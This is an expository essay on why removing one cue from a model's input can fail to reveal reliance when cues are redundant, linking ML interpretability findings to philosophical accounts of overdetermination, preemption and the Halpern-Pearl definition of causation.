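# Redundant Cues and Overdetermination: When Removing a Feature Fails to Show That a Model Relies on It

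## Single-cue edits and why a null result is ambiguous

Most inputs to a model contain several cues, meaning properties that carry information about the right output. A photograph of a cow, for example, shows the animal's shape, the texture of its hide, and often a field of grass behind it. Researchers want to know which of these cues a model relies on, partly because a model that depends on the grass will go wrong on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

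The common way to test whether a model relies on a cue is a single-cue edit, in which the tester changes one cue, holds the rest of the input fixed, and compares the two outputs. If the output changes, the tester concludes that the model relies on the cue. If the output stays the same, the model may still rely on the cue, and often does. Two cues in the same input are redundant when they carry the same signal and either could support the output alone. When a tester removes one of them, the other keeps the output the same.

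### Pairs of inputs that differ in one cue

Some researchers build the pairs by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended that creators of language datasets also write slightly altered copies of their test items, usually so that the right answer changes. One item pairs two photographs with the claim that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. In the altered copies, the dogs become cats or two dogs become three, making the claim false, so a model that still answers "true" has missed something. Models did much worse on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. A good score is weaker evidence because a contrast set can't include every input close to the original, and Gardner and colleagues warned that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power".

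In a contrast set, an unchanged output is usually a mistake, so the tester learns something from it. But removing a redundant cue doesn't change the right answer, and a model that used the cue can give the same output as one that never did.

Testers of language models mostly edit the prompt, for example by swapping a patient's gender in a medical question or deleting a hint. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's suggestion had shaped an answer by removing the suggestion and sampling the model four more times. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if that answer appeared at most once in the four new samples, and as non-influential if it appeared three or four times. They left cases with two repeats unscored. They add that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change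 in the answer. The model may still have relied on the suggestion internally.

Here, a model relies on a cue if changing that cue changes the output in at least one relevant setting of the other cues. One changed output is therefore enough to show reliance, while an unchanged output only rules out an effect in the setting tested. With ten other cues, each present or absent, there are 1,024 settings, and a tester would have to try all of them to rule out reliance by testing alone.

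A changed output can also be hard to interpret, because an edit nearly always changes more than the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence that the model relies on gender. A control edit addresses this problem. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, measures the error after a misleading edit and subtracts the error after a matched edit that does not mislead. On two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing an object did. A better comparison can therefore usually resolve a doubtful positive result, but a control edit of this kind cannot reveal a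 backup cue, because the backup remains in the input during the control too.

### Two cues, either of which is enough

The simplest case needs two cues and a rule: the output is 1 if cue A or cue B is present.

| Cue A | Cue B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| absent | absent | 0 |

In the top row, both cues are present and the output is 1. Removing only A leaves the output at 1, and so does removing only B. A tester who stops after these two null results may well conclude that neither cue matters, although the output depends on these two cues and nothing else. The output changes only in the bottom row, where both cues are absent, and a single edit to the top row cannot produce that case.

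A neural network can behave this way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. Changing an input slightly doesn't reveal its role either, because the gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a very small change) is zero where the output is flat.

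The same table comes up outside machine learning. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) invented an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everybody else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank would also have rejected Alice if she had been a man, because it would have checked her credit, or if her credit had been good, because it would never have looked. The but-for test, on which C caused E only if E would not have happened without C, therefore counts neither gender nor credit as a cause. Most people will feel that gender was to blame, since the bank never checked Alice's credit. Philosophers have long argued over how a theory of causation should handle causes that have backups.

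How well single edits detect the cues a model uses depends on how those cues combine. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare an OR rule like the one above with an AND rule, where the output needs both parts. They discuss parts inside a network, but the same logic applies to inputs. Single removals find both parts under AND, because removing either one breaks the output, but they find neither under OR, because the remaining part is enough to produce it.

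### Labels and scores

Classifiers usually add up evidence into a score and convert that score into a label, rather than following a simple OR rule. For example, a model might have a logit of −3 + 6A + 6B, where A and B are each 1 if that cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−logit). The model assigns the label "yes" when this probability is above one half.

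| Cues present | Logit | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 9 | 0.9999 | yes |
| one | 3 | 0.953 | yes |
| neither | −3 | 0.047 | no |

The label column matches the OR table. The label stays the same after either single edit and flips when both cues are removed. But removing one cue lowers the logit from 9 to 3, which cuts the odds from about 8,100:1 to about 20:1. Anyone who recorded the logit would see that the model relies on the cue.

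Each removal lowers the logit by exactly six, but the first lowers the probability by less than five percentage points, which a tester could easily attribute to noise, while the second lowers it by about ninety.

The choice of what to measure can decide the result. Heimersheim and Nanda advise testers to look at differences between logits, and warn that a yes-or-no measure can make a sizeable contributor look unimportant when its effect alone doesn't cross the threshold. Yang and colleagues object to counting changed answers for the same reason, since the count misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) switched off features inside the small language model GPT-2 that each favour a particular name as the answer. On prompts where the favoured name was correct, switching off one of them cut the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one by 0.67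 on average. Switching off fifteen together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the features did almost nothing.

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) count a cue as evidence for an image classifier's prediction if removing it lowers the logit of the predicted class, whether or not the predicted class changes. They keep only the cues whose removal lowers the logit by some minimum amount. This threshold is sensible for their purpose, but it would exclude a cue if other cues fully compensate for its removal.

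One cue can fully back up another even when the score is continuous. If the logit in the example is capped at 3, both cues together give 3, either cue alone gives 3, and neither gives −3. Removing one cue then leaves the label, the probability and the logit unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a similar case in which two neurons each push a third close to its ceiling, so the second push adds little to the first. Mueller considers the objection that continuous networks leave traces of partial causes, and replies that researchers generally discard effects below a minimum size, which turns the continuous measure into a yes or a no. Mueller also concedes that several causes inside a network usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown full overdetermination (several causes acting together, each sufficient)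 among the components of a large language model.

Testers often see only the model's answer, not its logits, and repeated sampling is a weak substitute for logits. If a model behaved as in the worked example, and one of the two cues were a user's suggestion, a tester using the four-sample rule from Zhou and colleagues would classify the suggestion as non-influential about 99 times in 100.

### What an unchanged output can mean

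An unchanged output has at least three possible explanations: the model doesn't use the cue, a backup cue kept the output the same, or the edit didn't remove the cue.

When removing a cue doesn't change a model's output, testers usually conclude that the model doesn't use the cue. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) distinguishes inputs that a program doesn't use from inputs that it uses but doesn't need. In ordinary software, a programmer can confirm that a program never reads a field by inspecting the code, and can then delete the field. If the field does affect the program, showing that it is unnecessary requires showing that the remaining inputs determine the required response in every case the program may encounter. Passing a set of tests shows this only for the tested cases. Inspection rarely works for neural networks, because nearly every input feeds into nearly every later calculation.

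Redundant cues are common in some kinds of material. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked at questions about long documents full of charts and tables. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92, but the text on page 7 also gives the figure, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34. If the marked chart is covered, the answer can still be found in the other three places. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it is correct to conclude that the chart is unnecessary, but wrong to conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the document. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had an exact restatement of a needed fact outside the marked place, and a human review suggested that the true share might be nearer a third.

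The same problem arises with components of a network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one if the experimenter measures components one at a time on the intact model.

A failed edit can also produce a null result. Part of the object may remain in the picture, or the rewritten sentence may still imply what the old one stated. Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the removal failed or left conspicuous traces of editing. Failed edits are harder to detect in text. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged whether each edit had changed what it was meant to change and kept what it was meant to keep. Their agreement on which edits to accept ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly because one judge was much stricter. When judges disagree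 this much, their approval is only weak evidence that an edit succeeded.

When two cues always agree in the data, the backup reading becomes much more likely. Suppose that A and B are both present in every "yes" example and both absent in every "no" example. Three models with the logits −3 + 12A, −3 + 12B, and −3 + 6A + 6B (the worked example) then fit the data equally well, because each gives 9 when both cues are present and −3 when neither is. We can't tell them apart with more data of this kind. Removing A from a "yes" example would flip the first model's label, leave the second model's logit unchanged, and lower the third model's logit from 9 to 3 without changing its label.

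In a model this simple, training leads the model to use both cues if their weights start equal. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts each cue's weight according to the error and the cue's value. Two cues with the same value in every example therefore get the same adjustments, and their weights stay equal. Many training procedures also penalize large weights, which favors using both cues, because the sum of squared weights is 72 when the weight is split evenly and 144 when one cue has all of it. Real networks learn some cues more easily than others, so their split may be far from even. But test data drawn from the same source as the training data will also contain both cues together, so when a tester removes one cue from an input, the other is still available as a backup.

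Real datasets have gaps of this sort. Gardner and colleagues note that in one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where the first sentence implies the second, in either the training or the test data.

### Reliance, necessity and sufficiency

Necessity, sufficiency and reliance are different properties. A cue is necessary in a given input if removing it, with the other cues unchanged, changes the output. It is sufficient if it would produce the output alone. Reliance requires only that the cue make a difference in some relevant setting. In the top row of the OR table, A is sufficient but not necessary, and the model relies on it. If we replace OR with AND, A becomes necessary but not sufficient, and the model still relies on it. Removing A from the full input tests only whether A is necessary there.

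Necessity and sufficiency also come in degrees. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) defines a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency for a feature of a text. Calculating them requires knowing how removing or adding the feature would affect the label.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features. The classifier outputs 1 if at least two of the first three features are 1, and it ignores the fourth. When all four are 1, three minimal groups of features are each enough to guarantee the output: the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third. The paper defines a feature as necessary if it belongs to every such group and relevant if it belongs to at least one. Relevance in this sense is close to reliance. The first three features are all relevant,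 but none is necessary. Changing any single feature leaves the output at 1, so single-feature edits can't distinguish the three features the classifier uses from the one it ignores.

Deciding whether a feature is necessary also takes less computation than deciding whether it is relevant. Huang and colleagues show that necessity requires only one check, of whether the remaining features still guarantee the output. Relevance can require searching through combinations of features. They prove that even for classifiers in which raising a feature never lowers the output, deciding relevance is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Some researchers accept part of this extra computation and change several cues at once. For instance, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) estimates how necessary a word is by altering groups of words that include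 it.

Whether a system counts as relying on a cue depends heavily on what "relevant" means in the definition of reliance. If the two cues will always agree where the system is used, a tester may not care what happens when they disagree. But that requires a prediction about future inputs, and *Less Is Harder Than More* notes that removing a feature may preserve every decision on a benchmark and still fail on another input that the deployed system accepts.

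The same difficulty arises when inferring a trained system's goals. If an agent has trained only in mazes with green exits, "reach the exit" and "reach green things" may both predict all the behaviour seen. If the exit is then turned grey and the agent finds it anyway, the agent may still have a goal involving green.

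## Overdetermination and preemption in theories of causation

Editing a single cue applies the but-for test to a model. Most repairs philosophers have proposed for this test either start from David Lewis's theory of causation or react against it.

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) builds on David Hume's remark that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. For Lewis, an event E depends causally on another event C if E would not have occurred without C. To judge whether E would have occurred, we consider possible situations in which C is absent and as little else as possible differs from what happened. A careful single-cue edit similarly removes one cue and changes as little else in the input as possible.

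But on Lewis's theory, c causes e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e, even if e would have occurred without c. For example, c causes e if d would not have occurred without c, and e would not have occurred without d. Such a chain doesn't guarantee that e depends on c, because dependence doesn't always carry over from one link to the next.

Lewis needed the chains to handle preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from producing it. *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) illustrates the easier kind, early preemption, with a circuit of idealized neurons. Neurons C1 and C2 both fire, and each sends a signal towards a third neuron, E. A branch of C1's signal blocks C2's signal partway, so only C1's signal reaches E. If C1 had not fired, C2's signal would have made E fire anyway, so C1 fails the but-for test even though it was the cause.

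The theory can still count C1 as a cause of E through a chain of dependence. Let D be a neuron on the path from C1 to E that fires after the blocking branch has split off. D would not have fired without C1, and E would not have fired without D, because by then the signal from C2 could no longer reach E.

For this last step, Lewis held that we should suppose C1 still fired and blocked the signal from C2, but somehow failed to set off D. One might instead infer that if D had not fired, C1 had not fired either, which would have left the signal from C2 free to reach E. Lewis rejected this way of reasoning back to a different past. An experimenter who switches off one component in the middle of a computation creates the kind of situation he described.

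### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers usually illustrate the harder cases with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and either rock alone would shatter it.

Suppose first that the rocks hit at the same moment. This is overdetermination, because each throw is sufficient to shatter the bottle and neither takes precedence. If either throw had not happened, the other would still have shattered the bottle. Neither throw therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, although nothing else could have broken the bottle. Chains of dependence don't help, because the shattering doesn't depend on anything that happens to either rock along the way.

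In 1973 Lewis set cases of overdetermination aside for lack of "firm naive opinions" about them. The *Postscripts* add only that the two events have equal claims to be causes, so either both count or neither does. Schaffer (2003) calls them overdetermining causes if they are causally on a par, which rules out cases where one of two rocks arrives first or knocks the other off course.

Now suppose that Suzy's rock does arrive first. It shatters the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood. Nearly everybody would call Suzy's throw the cause and Billy's throw a backup. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause, as before. This time chains of dependence fail as well, even though this is a case of preemption. A chain would need some event between Suzy's throw and the shattering without which the bottle would have survived, and there is none, because Billy's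 rock stays on course until the bottle is gone. If Suzy's rock had vanished an inch from the glass, Billy's would have shattered the bottle. Lewis called this late preemption and admitted that he had ignored it for years.

The problem was ignored because a solution seemed to be available. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and we could call that a different shattering. Lewis called an event fragile if it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner. If effects are fragile enough, they depend on each of their redundant causes. People who test models do something similar when they record the logit instead of the label.

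Lewis rejected this solution because it produces too many causes. Suppose eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner and a ninth doesn't. A ninth bullet would have made the death slightly different. If the death is fragile enough to depend on each of the eight shots, it also depends on the ninth soldier's not shooting, which then counts as a cause too. Similarly, a man who eats a big dinner before some poisoned chocolates dies a little later than he would have on an empty stomach, but we don't usually count the dinner as a cause of his death. We would need a fine standard for some candidates and a coarse one for others, and Lewis had no rule for when to switch. Counting every shift in a logit as reliance raises the same problem, because nearly every edit shifts the logit a little.

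In 1986, Lewis proposed quasi-dependence, the idea that whether a process is causal should depend only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is present. Suzy's throw, the rock's flight and the impact match those in many cases where Billy is absent, and in most of those cases the shattering depends on the throw. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause even when Billy is present. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to present one cue without its backup and see whether the output appears. But inferring that the cue also produces the output when the backup is present assumes that the model processes the cue the same way in both cases, and the output alone can't confirm this.

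### Trumping and influence

In late preemption, the backup never reaches the bottle, but Jonathan Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) describes cases in which nothing interrupts the backup. In one, a law of magic makes the first spell cast each day take effect at midnight. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince into a frog. At six Morgana casts the same spell, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell seems to be the cause because it came first. But no process leading from Morgana's spell is cut short, and without Merlin's spell the prince would have become the same frog at the same time. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Merlin's spell even if we treat it as fragile, defined by its exact time and manner. Schaffer concluded that the existing counterfactual theories couldn't handle preemption. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, found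 little reason to class trumping as preemption.

*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) presents a programming language for drawing and analysing causal diagrams, and includes a military example. A general and a major both order a private to charge, and the private charges. The private follows the general's order whatever the major says, so replacing the general's order with "retreat" would change the outcome, but replacing the major's would not. Silencing the general would also change nothing, because the major's order is enough to make the private charge.

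Deleting either officer's order alone doesn't change what the private does, so deletions alone don't show which officer the private relies on. Replacing one order with a conflicting one shows, in a single edit, that the private relies on the general. Replacing a cue can therefore reveal reliance that removing it misses, at least when one cue outranks the other.

Lewis's last theory, published in 2000, uses the same contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces this revision to doubts about how the original theory treated preemption. On the new account, c influences e if a range of versions of c would have led to a range of versions of e, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. The account considers when and how the effect would have happened, as well as whether it would have happened at all. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock,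 or thrown it a little earlier, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas similar changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

The word "almost" is a problem, however, because Billy's rock stirs the air on its way and so alters the shattering very slightly. Defenders of the theory have to dismiss this influence as too small to count. The big dinner is also a problem again, because a larger or smaller dinner would have changed the time of death.

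### Sufficient sets and production

Other theories start from conditions that were sufficient for the effect. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. Those other conditions would not have burned down the house without the short circuit. The whole combination is unnecessary because houses also burn down in other ways.

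Richard Wright developed a similar test for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The but-for test would excuse two wrongdoers whenever each had done enough to cause the damage alone, so courts need an alternative. Under Wright's test, NESS, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. As Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, A caused B if some set of events that actually occurred, including A, was sufficient for B, and the same set without A was not. Suppose that lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest, and either would have burned it down. The lightning is a sufficient set by itself, and so is the match, so both count as causes. The two rocks that hit together count as causes for the same reason.

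NESS does well with overdetermination but has difficulty with preemption. In an example Wright discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not, so Claire appears to have caused it. Wright answered that the set is incomplete because it must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since if Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, she either dies of the poison or is already dead by the time it would act. Wright's condition plainly matters, but explaining why requires an account of sufficiency that distinguishes guaranteeing the death from bringing it about.

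In "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004), Ned Hall concluded that the word "cause" covers both dependence, in Lewis's sense, and production, in which one event helps to generate another through a connected process. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suzy's throw produces the shattering in both bottle cases, although the shattering doesn't depend on it. Conversely, suppose that Billy had stayed at home and a friend had stopped a passer-by from catching Suzy's rock. The shattering would then depend on the friend's action, but that action wouldn't produce it, because no process would connect the two.

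On Hall's view, a removal experiment measures dependence. If removing a feature doesn't change the output, the feature may still have helped produce it. To show that it did, we have to trace the process that led to the output.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the most influential formal treatment of these cases. They describe a situation using variables and structural equations, where each equation determines one variable's value from others. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we fix it at a chosen value, ignore the equation that normally sets it, and solve the remaining equations. They published a definition of causation in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it.

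In the modified version, a set of variables X with the actual values x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X actually has the values x, and the outcome actually occurs.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

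If W is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 extends that test by letting us hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause of the fire.

For late preemption, Halpern uses five variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether Suzy's rock hits, whether Billy's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

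| What we change or hold | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no | yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | no | yes | yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" | no | no | no |
| Billy doesn't throw | yes | no | yes |

The second row is the ordinary but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, false, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because without it Suzy's rock still hits, and holding any of the other variables at its actual value leaves the bottle broken. The two throws together meet AC2 but fail AC3, because Suzy's throw meets AC2 by itself, so Billy's throw isn't part of a cause either.

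When the rocks hit together, each rock hits if its owner throws, and both "hits" variables are true. If we remove Suzy's throw and hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, the bottle still shatters. Whichever variables we hold at their actual values, removing one throw alone never prevents the shattering. Removing both throws does, so the pair is a cause, and in Halpern's terms each throw is part of a cause but not a cause by itself.

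The definition becomes simpler when the only variables are the input's cues and the output. Freezing the other cues at their actual values then has no effect, because they would have kept those values anyway. If cues can only be present or absent, a set of present cues is a cause exactly when it is a minimal removal set, meaning that removing the whole set changes the output but removing only part of it does not.

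In this setting NESS picks out the same cues, if we call a set sufficient when fixing its members guarantees the output whatever values the other cues take. If we fix one cue in a minimal removal set and every cue outside the set, the output can't change, because only part of the removal set is free to vary. If we then free that cue, the whole set can vary and the output can change, so the cue is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Conversely, if freeing one cue makes a sufficient set insufficient, some change involving that cue alters the output, and the smallest group of changes that does so must include it. For richer models with intermediate variables, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gave conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition.

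### What the earlier versions allowed

The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us suppose that other variables had values they didn't actually have. When the rocks hit together, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause and not merely as part of one. The same reasoning applies to Billy's throw.

This permission is too broad by itself, because it would make Billy's late throw a cause if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw. The earlier versions therefore add a requirement that, with the imagined changes in place, the candidate cause must still bring about the outcome when any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's late throw fails this requirement. If Suzy doesn't throw and "Billy's rock hits" is returned to its actual value, "no", the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

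The 2005 version tightened the clause because of a counterexample about a prisoner. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because it lets us imagine that the second man shot and the third didn't, in which case the death would depend on the loading. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to occur when only some of the imagined changes are made. If the only change is that the third man doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

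Both earlier versions also give an odd result in some elections. Suppose that A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Both versions count all 17 of A's voters as causes of the victory, and none of B's. But if we add a third candidate whom nobody votes for, they count B's voters as causes of A's victory too. Suppose eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, for a result of 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had then also switched to the third candidate, that candidate would have tied with A. The modified version avoids this result because it doesn't allow us to assume the first eight switches when testing whether one of B's voters is a cause.

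Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones. All three versions count every event that passes the but-for test as a cause. They differ mainly over redundancy. Under the earlier versions, each overdetermining event is a cause in its own right, and Halpern concedes that one might prefer that verdict. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing cases where both events are needed from cases where either is enough. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a cause under all three versions, but if either would be enough, the modified version counts each as only part of a cause.

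### The verdict depends on an intermediate variable

The definition's treatment of late preemption depends on representing whose rock hit. Without the two "hits" variables, the model contains only the OR rule that the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws, which also holds when the rocks arrive together. Under the modified version, the two throws then become a joint cause, and Suzy's has no priority over Billy's.

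Whether a tester removes Suzy's throw, Billy's throw, both or neither, the bottle will behave the same way in late preemption as in overdetermination. More trials of this kind can't help, because these are the only four settings. To tell the two cases apart, the tester must observe or alter something between the throws and the shattering, or record the outcome in more detail, such as the exact time the bottle shatters.

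Halpern uses the forest fire example to show how much a verdict about causation depends on the choice of intermediate variables. In every row below, lightning and a match both occur and either is enough to start the fire, but the modified definition gives a different verdict in each.

| What the model records besides lightning, match and fire | Verdict |
|---|---|
| nothing | lightning and match are jointly a cause |
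| whether the fire came from lightning only, match only, or both | lightning is a cause, and so is the match |
| whether the fire came from the match only | lightning is a cause, and the match isn't even part of one |

Halpern regards this as a strength. If we include a variable for how the fire started, we presumably care how it started, and the lightning contributed to the way this fire came about even though another fire would have followed without it. In the 2014 paper, Halpern adds that the definition rightly shifts the dispute to which model best represents the situation.

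Walkingshaw and Erwig do something similar with the private whom both a general and a major order to charge. When the diagram contains only the two orders and the charge, their program returns either order as a cause. They then add a node for the major's "effective" order, which is inactive whenever the general has given one. The program then returns only the general's order, although the private charges in the same circumstances as before. They say researchers often start with the verdict they want and adjust the diagram until it produces it.

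Adding a variable to the diagram for whose rock hit may be harmless in an invented story, because the author decides which one did. Whether a trained model has such a variable depends on its internal workings, so a tester who adds one just to get a single cause is assuming that it exists.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far classify events as causes or non-causes, and some add an intermediate category for parts of causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, used the 2001 definition to give each non-cause a degree of responsibility of 0 and each cause a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause.

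Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his six voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch, making it 6–5, before any one vote can decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, it would be 1/501.

Under the modified definition, by contrast, no single voter is a cause of the 11–0 result, but any six voters together are, because the result changes only if at least six switch. There are 462 such groups, and every voter belongs to some of them. Each voter's responsibility is 1/6, which is one divided by the size of the smallest such group that includes the voter.

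The same arithmetic applies to redundant cues. If either of two cues is enough, each has responsibility 1/2. In the previous section, the answer to the question about mudslinging appeared in four places in one document. If a model could read the answer from any of them, each place would have responsibility 1/4, and a tester would have to cover all four to change the output. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers may want each component to have low responsibility, because the system can then survive failures.

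For late preemption, the degree of responsibility again depends on the model. If the only variables are the throws and the shattering, Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2, because Billy's throw must be removed before the shattering depends on hers. Adding the two "hits" variables raises it to 1, because "Billy's rock hits" is already "no" and holding it there doesn't count as a change. But this relies on a strange situation in which Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we exclude such settings as unreasonable, as Chockler and Halpern allow, Suzy's responsibility drops back to 1/2.

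The measure also ignores how much each cause contributes. In another of Halpern's examples, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. Both vote for Mr. B, but each may split their votes. The smaller voter has responsibility 1/2, because a 4–4 split by the larger voter would make the other 3 votes decisive. The responsibility would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. Halpern calls the definition naive and considers alternatives, such as giving voters different weights or counting how many different changes would make a vote decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) notes that the original measure qualitatively matches people's judgements of responsibility. According to Halpern, though, later experiments suggest that people also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive.

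Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. They call this average the degree of blame, though it is also useful where nobody is at fault. The three models in the earlier example fit the same data equally well, one using only cue A, one using only cue B, and one using both. When both cues are present, A's responsibility for the label "yes" is 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 1/2 in the third. For a tester who thinks the three equally likely, the average is 1/2. If the tester then removes A and the label stays the same, that result rules out only the first model, so the average falls to 1/4 rather than zero.

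### Jane, Julie and the line between the categories

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition draws the line between overdetermination and preemption in the wrong place. In one example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Julie passes the but-for test, because half a dose would not have killed him. Jane fails it, and AC3 also rules her out as part of a larger cause, because changing Julie's action alone is enough to save Bob. NESS also excludes Jane, but the two earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count her as a cause.

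The verdict on Jane changes in odd ways when the story does, though leaving her out may seem reasonable. If Julie's only options were a whole dose and half a dose, changing her action alone couldn't save Bob, because two halves make a lethal dose. Both women would have to act differently, so Jane would become part of a cause, even though the only change to the story is in what Julie could have done instead. Jane also becomes part of a cause if Julie is replaced by Mary and Mia, who each give Bob 99% of a dose, although Jane's share of the total poison is then smaller than before.

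Dyrkolbotn argues that preemption requires proof. Billy's late throw can be ruled out as a cause because his rock never hit the bottle, and the model contains a variable that records this. Nothing in the story of Jane and Julie shows that anything stopped Jane's poison from working. A theory should therefore treat Jane as a contributor unless some variable, not itself a cause of the death, indicates that something blocked her contribution. Dyrkolbotn also objects that the definition gets the bottle case right for a poor reason, since it requires us to imagine an accurate throw that misses.

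Halpern had already considered a case with the same structure in the 2015 paper. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Halpern accepts that B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, but says that the right answer isn't clear and suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame. The earlier versions of the definition have a similar weakness, because their verdict on B depends on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount.

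This only partly answers Dyrkolbotn. It gives B some of the blame if we are uncertain about how much each company dumped, but it doesn't explain why Jane's status should depend on Julie's unused options. Dyrkolbotn has the stronger argument if "cause" means anything that contributed. But if it means something whose absence could have mattered given the available alternatives, we should expect causal status to depend on those alternatives.

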